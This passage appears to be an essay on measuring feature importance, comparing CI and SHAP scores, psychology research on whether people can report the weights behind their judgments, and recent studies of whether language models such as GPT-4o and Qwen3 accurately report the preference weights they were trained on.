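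The CI and SHAP scores have a correlation of 0.80, but they differ on the most important features. They rank different features first, and CI ranks capital loss second while SHAP ranks it seventh. Most of the correlation comes from the bottom of the list, where both scores give little importance to race, native country and type of employer. An analyst could therefore use either score to discard weak features, but the top three features would depend on which score the analyst chose.

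This is a reason for caution about a more recent result. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compute main effects and interactions when features are correlated. It compares the main effects with SHAP-based explanations on several datasets and kinds of model, partly by rank correlations between global scores, and reports "strong overall agreement".

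We expect these two scores to agree because both measure how predictions vary around their average, and when features are independent, only interactions make them differ. Ferrere and colleagues find that main effects and pairwise interactions often capture most of the variance in a model's output, so higher-order interactions often can't make the scores differ much. The agreement doesn't extend to scores based on the range, such as CI.

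### Whether people know their own weights

An analyst can measure how much weight a person gives to a feature such as gender by asking the person or by fitting a regression to the person's judgments or choices, and can then compare the two results. Asking is not an option with a random forest.

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such comparisons in 1971 and found "serious discrepancies between subjective and computed relative weights". Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson relied on this conclusion in a 1977 article, where they argued that people have little access to their own mental processes.

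*Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) reviewed the same literature and newer studies, and concluded that the claim of serious discrepancies was no longer justified, if it ever had been. Edwards had a stake in the answer because his own method of decision analysis relies on asking people for their weights.

Their most interesting argument concerns the computed weights. Many of the early studies used Hoffman's measure, which equals the squared standardized coefficient when features are uncorrelated. Consider a judge whose standardized coefficients for three features are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and who reports these proportions perfectly:

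| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Computed relative weight | 76% | 19% | 5% |

The judge appears to exaggerate the minor features only because an unsquared score is being compared with a squared one. In several studies in the review, stated weights are likewise more even than computed ones. In Slovic's own 1969 study of two stockbrokers, their stated weights were close to the size of each feature's effect and less extreme than its share of the variance.

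In 1976, Berndt Brehmer and Gunilla Qvarnström told people the ratio in which to weight two features and then examined their judgments. The slopes relating the judgments to the features matched that ratio better than the features' shares of variance did. People seem to understand "weight" as a slope, which puts them closer to decision analysts than to statisticians who divide up variance.

Not every discrepancy disappears this way. In a 1972 study of stock selection, the average stated and fitted weights had a correlation of 0.79 for students but only 0.34 for stockbrokers. The fitted weights were sizes of effects, so squaring can't explain the discrepancy. Slovic suggested that the brokers' judgments had become automatic with experience, while the students had learned the task recently and could still describe what they did.

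The fitted weights may also be wrong. George Huber and colleagues followed 30 job seekers until they accepted a job. A model using each person's stated weights ranked the accepted job first for 18 of them, compared with nine for a model using weights fitted to the person's earlier ratings of job descriptions. Neither model could be right every time, because a job offer also depends on the employer.

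### Teaching people a pricing formula

Both stated and fitted weights can be wrong, so it would help to know the true ones. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, arranged this by teaching people a formula without showing it to them. Nine students each saw 100 imaginary diamonds, with ratings from 0 to 10 for cut, color, clarity and carat. They guessed the price of each diamond and then saw the correct price, which a computer calculated as

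price = 200 cut + 50 color + 100 clarity + 400 carat + 500 + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of $300. All four ratings had the same range, so the coefficients are proportional to the utility weights, and a student would give the same answer whether thinking in terms of slopes or swings.

After the last diamond, the students ranked the four features by importance. They then gave the least important feature 10 points and rated the others in proportion. John and Edwards also fitted a regression to each student's price guesses. They applied each set of weights to the 100 diamonds and correlated the resulting values with those from the correct weights.

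| Source of weights | Median correlation with the correct values |
|---|---|
| Regression on the student's guesses | 0.97 |
| Student's ratios | 0.94 |
| Student's ranking | 0.94 |
| Equal weights for all four features | 0.76 |
| Carat only | 0.86 |

The students had learned the formula from examples alone, so they couldn't have been repeating a rule they had been told. Nisbett and Wilson had explained accurate reports by clinicians and stockbrokers that way. The students' accurate reports are therefore good evidence that some people can state the weights they use. But three of the nine students gave weights that didn't fit their guesses. All three ranked cut first, although their guesses showed they had learned the formula.

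The correlations also make the students' knowledge look more exact than it was. Someone who knew only the correct order and used weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would score about 0.97 with uncorrelated features, even though the correct weights are in the ratio 8:4:2:1. A student could therefore score 0.94 while knowing little more than the order.

A second experiment, with eight other students, used correlated features. Four students saw diamonds whose color and clarity had a correlation of 0.86, and all eight methods of obtaining weights gave median correlations of at least 0.94. These high medians are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any positive weights give similar totals when the features are positively correlated. John and Edwards made the same criticism of an earlier experiment. The other four students saw diamonds with strong negative correlations between features, such as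 −0.95 between color and clarity. Two of these students failed to learn the formula well, and the results were inconclusive.

Negative correlations between attributes are common in real decisions. If one apartment is cheaper, larger and closer to work than another, nobody considers the worse one for long. The apartments left on the list are each good in some ways and bad in others. Accurate weights matter most for such a list, but the experiment provides the least evidence about this case.

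### Language models that report their weights

Researchers have recently repeated this kind of experiment with large language models. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini:

1. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos.
2. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height. Each weight applied to a feature rescaled by its range, so these are utility weights, except that they can be negative and don't sum to 1.
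3. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
4. They gave the models 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to the answers.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature.

Because the weights are random, the models can't guess them by common sense. Macbeth, for example, is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also can't infer the weights from their earlier answers, since the conversations are separate.

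| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights and the weights used to generate the training choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same, after training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original, untrained model and the trained model's fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Training on accurate reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to generate themselves. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with the highest correlation found in people, about 0.80.

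The models clearly learned something about their weights, but these correlations don't show that they learned the sizes. With weights spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reported every sign correctly but gave every weight the same size would reach a correlation of about 0.87. With the correct sign for only four features in five, it would still reach 0.54. The correlation would also be the same if every reported weight were twice its true size. A better test would compare reported and actual sizes for the features whose sign the model gets right.

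On the other hand, noise in the fitted weights lowers the correlation. Five weights estimated from only fifty choices are imprecise, so even if a report were perfect, its correlation with them would have been below 1.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field. But it notes, as Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge, that training may have taught the model to choose like Macbeth and, separately, to describe Macbeth's tastes. The model's report would then be accurate without coming from the process that makes its choices.

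In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined this in Qwen3, a family of open models whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. They again used 100 characters with five weights each, and trained the models only on choices, not on describing them. Partway through training, the largest model's fitted weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its fitted weights. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately.

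Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate. In two of these models, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

To test whether choices and reports have a common source, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same character. One model in each pair reported accurately and the other didn't. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained components contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the same stored information as the choices, but the two groups overlap too much for the test to show whether a single model's reports do.

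### What fitted weights show about utility

In all these studies of language models, the fitted weights are the standard that the reports have to meet. They come from a logistic regression on the difference between two options, A and B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ b_j d_j))

P(A) is the probability of choosing A, and d_j is A's advantage on feature j as a fraction of that feature's range. The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which one feature trades off against the other. If b_1 is twice b_2, moving feature 1 across half its range is worth as much as moving feature 2 across all of it.

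The overall size of a person's weights reflects how consistently they choose, not their utility. Suppose one person has weights of 2 and 1 on two features, and another has 4 and 2. If A is better by half the range on the first feature and equal on the second, the first person picks A 73% of the time and the second 88%. Both make the same trade-offs, but the second person is more consistent. Atkinson and colleagues remove this difference by rescaling each set of weights so that the largest is 100.

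Choices also can't show how good the options are overall, because anything that adds the same amount to the value of both options cancels out. Someone choosing between two terrible apartments could have the same fitted weights as someone choosing between two wonderful ones.

The weights also depend on the assumed shape of the utility functions. As Shanteau points out, a feature's effect on a judgment can appear in its weight or in the values on its scale. If a renter doesn't mind a commute until it exceeds ten miles, a linear fit gives distance a weight near zero for apartments within ten miles and a large weight for apartments farther away, even though the renter's utility function is the same. People also fail to adjust their weights fully when a feature's range changes, so weights fitted to one list of options may not predict choices from another.

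Correlated features cause the same problem here as with trained models. In the second diamond experiment, each point of clarity added $20 to the price. But clarity rose and fell with color, and ordinary regression on the 100 prices gave clarity a negative weight. Ridge regression gave it a positive one. Since regression can estimate the wrong weights even for a formula the experimenters wrote, a discrepancy between someone's stated and fitted weights doesn't prove that the person is wrong.

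Even weights that fit the choices perfectly don't show whose preferences those choices express. GPT-4o had a different set of weights for each of 100 characters, so Macbeth's weights for condos describe how the model chooses for Macbeth and don't show what preferences, if any, it has of its own.

A fitted weight also describes a feature as the analyst measured it, which may not be the feature the person had in mind. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward. Stated priorities had almost no relation to the fitted weights on average when the researchers measured each quality by properties of the text, but the relation was positive when they measured the same qualities by how other participants perceived the responses. Most of the text measures corresponded only weakly to the perceptions they were meant to capture.
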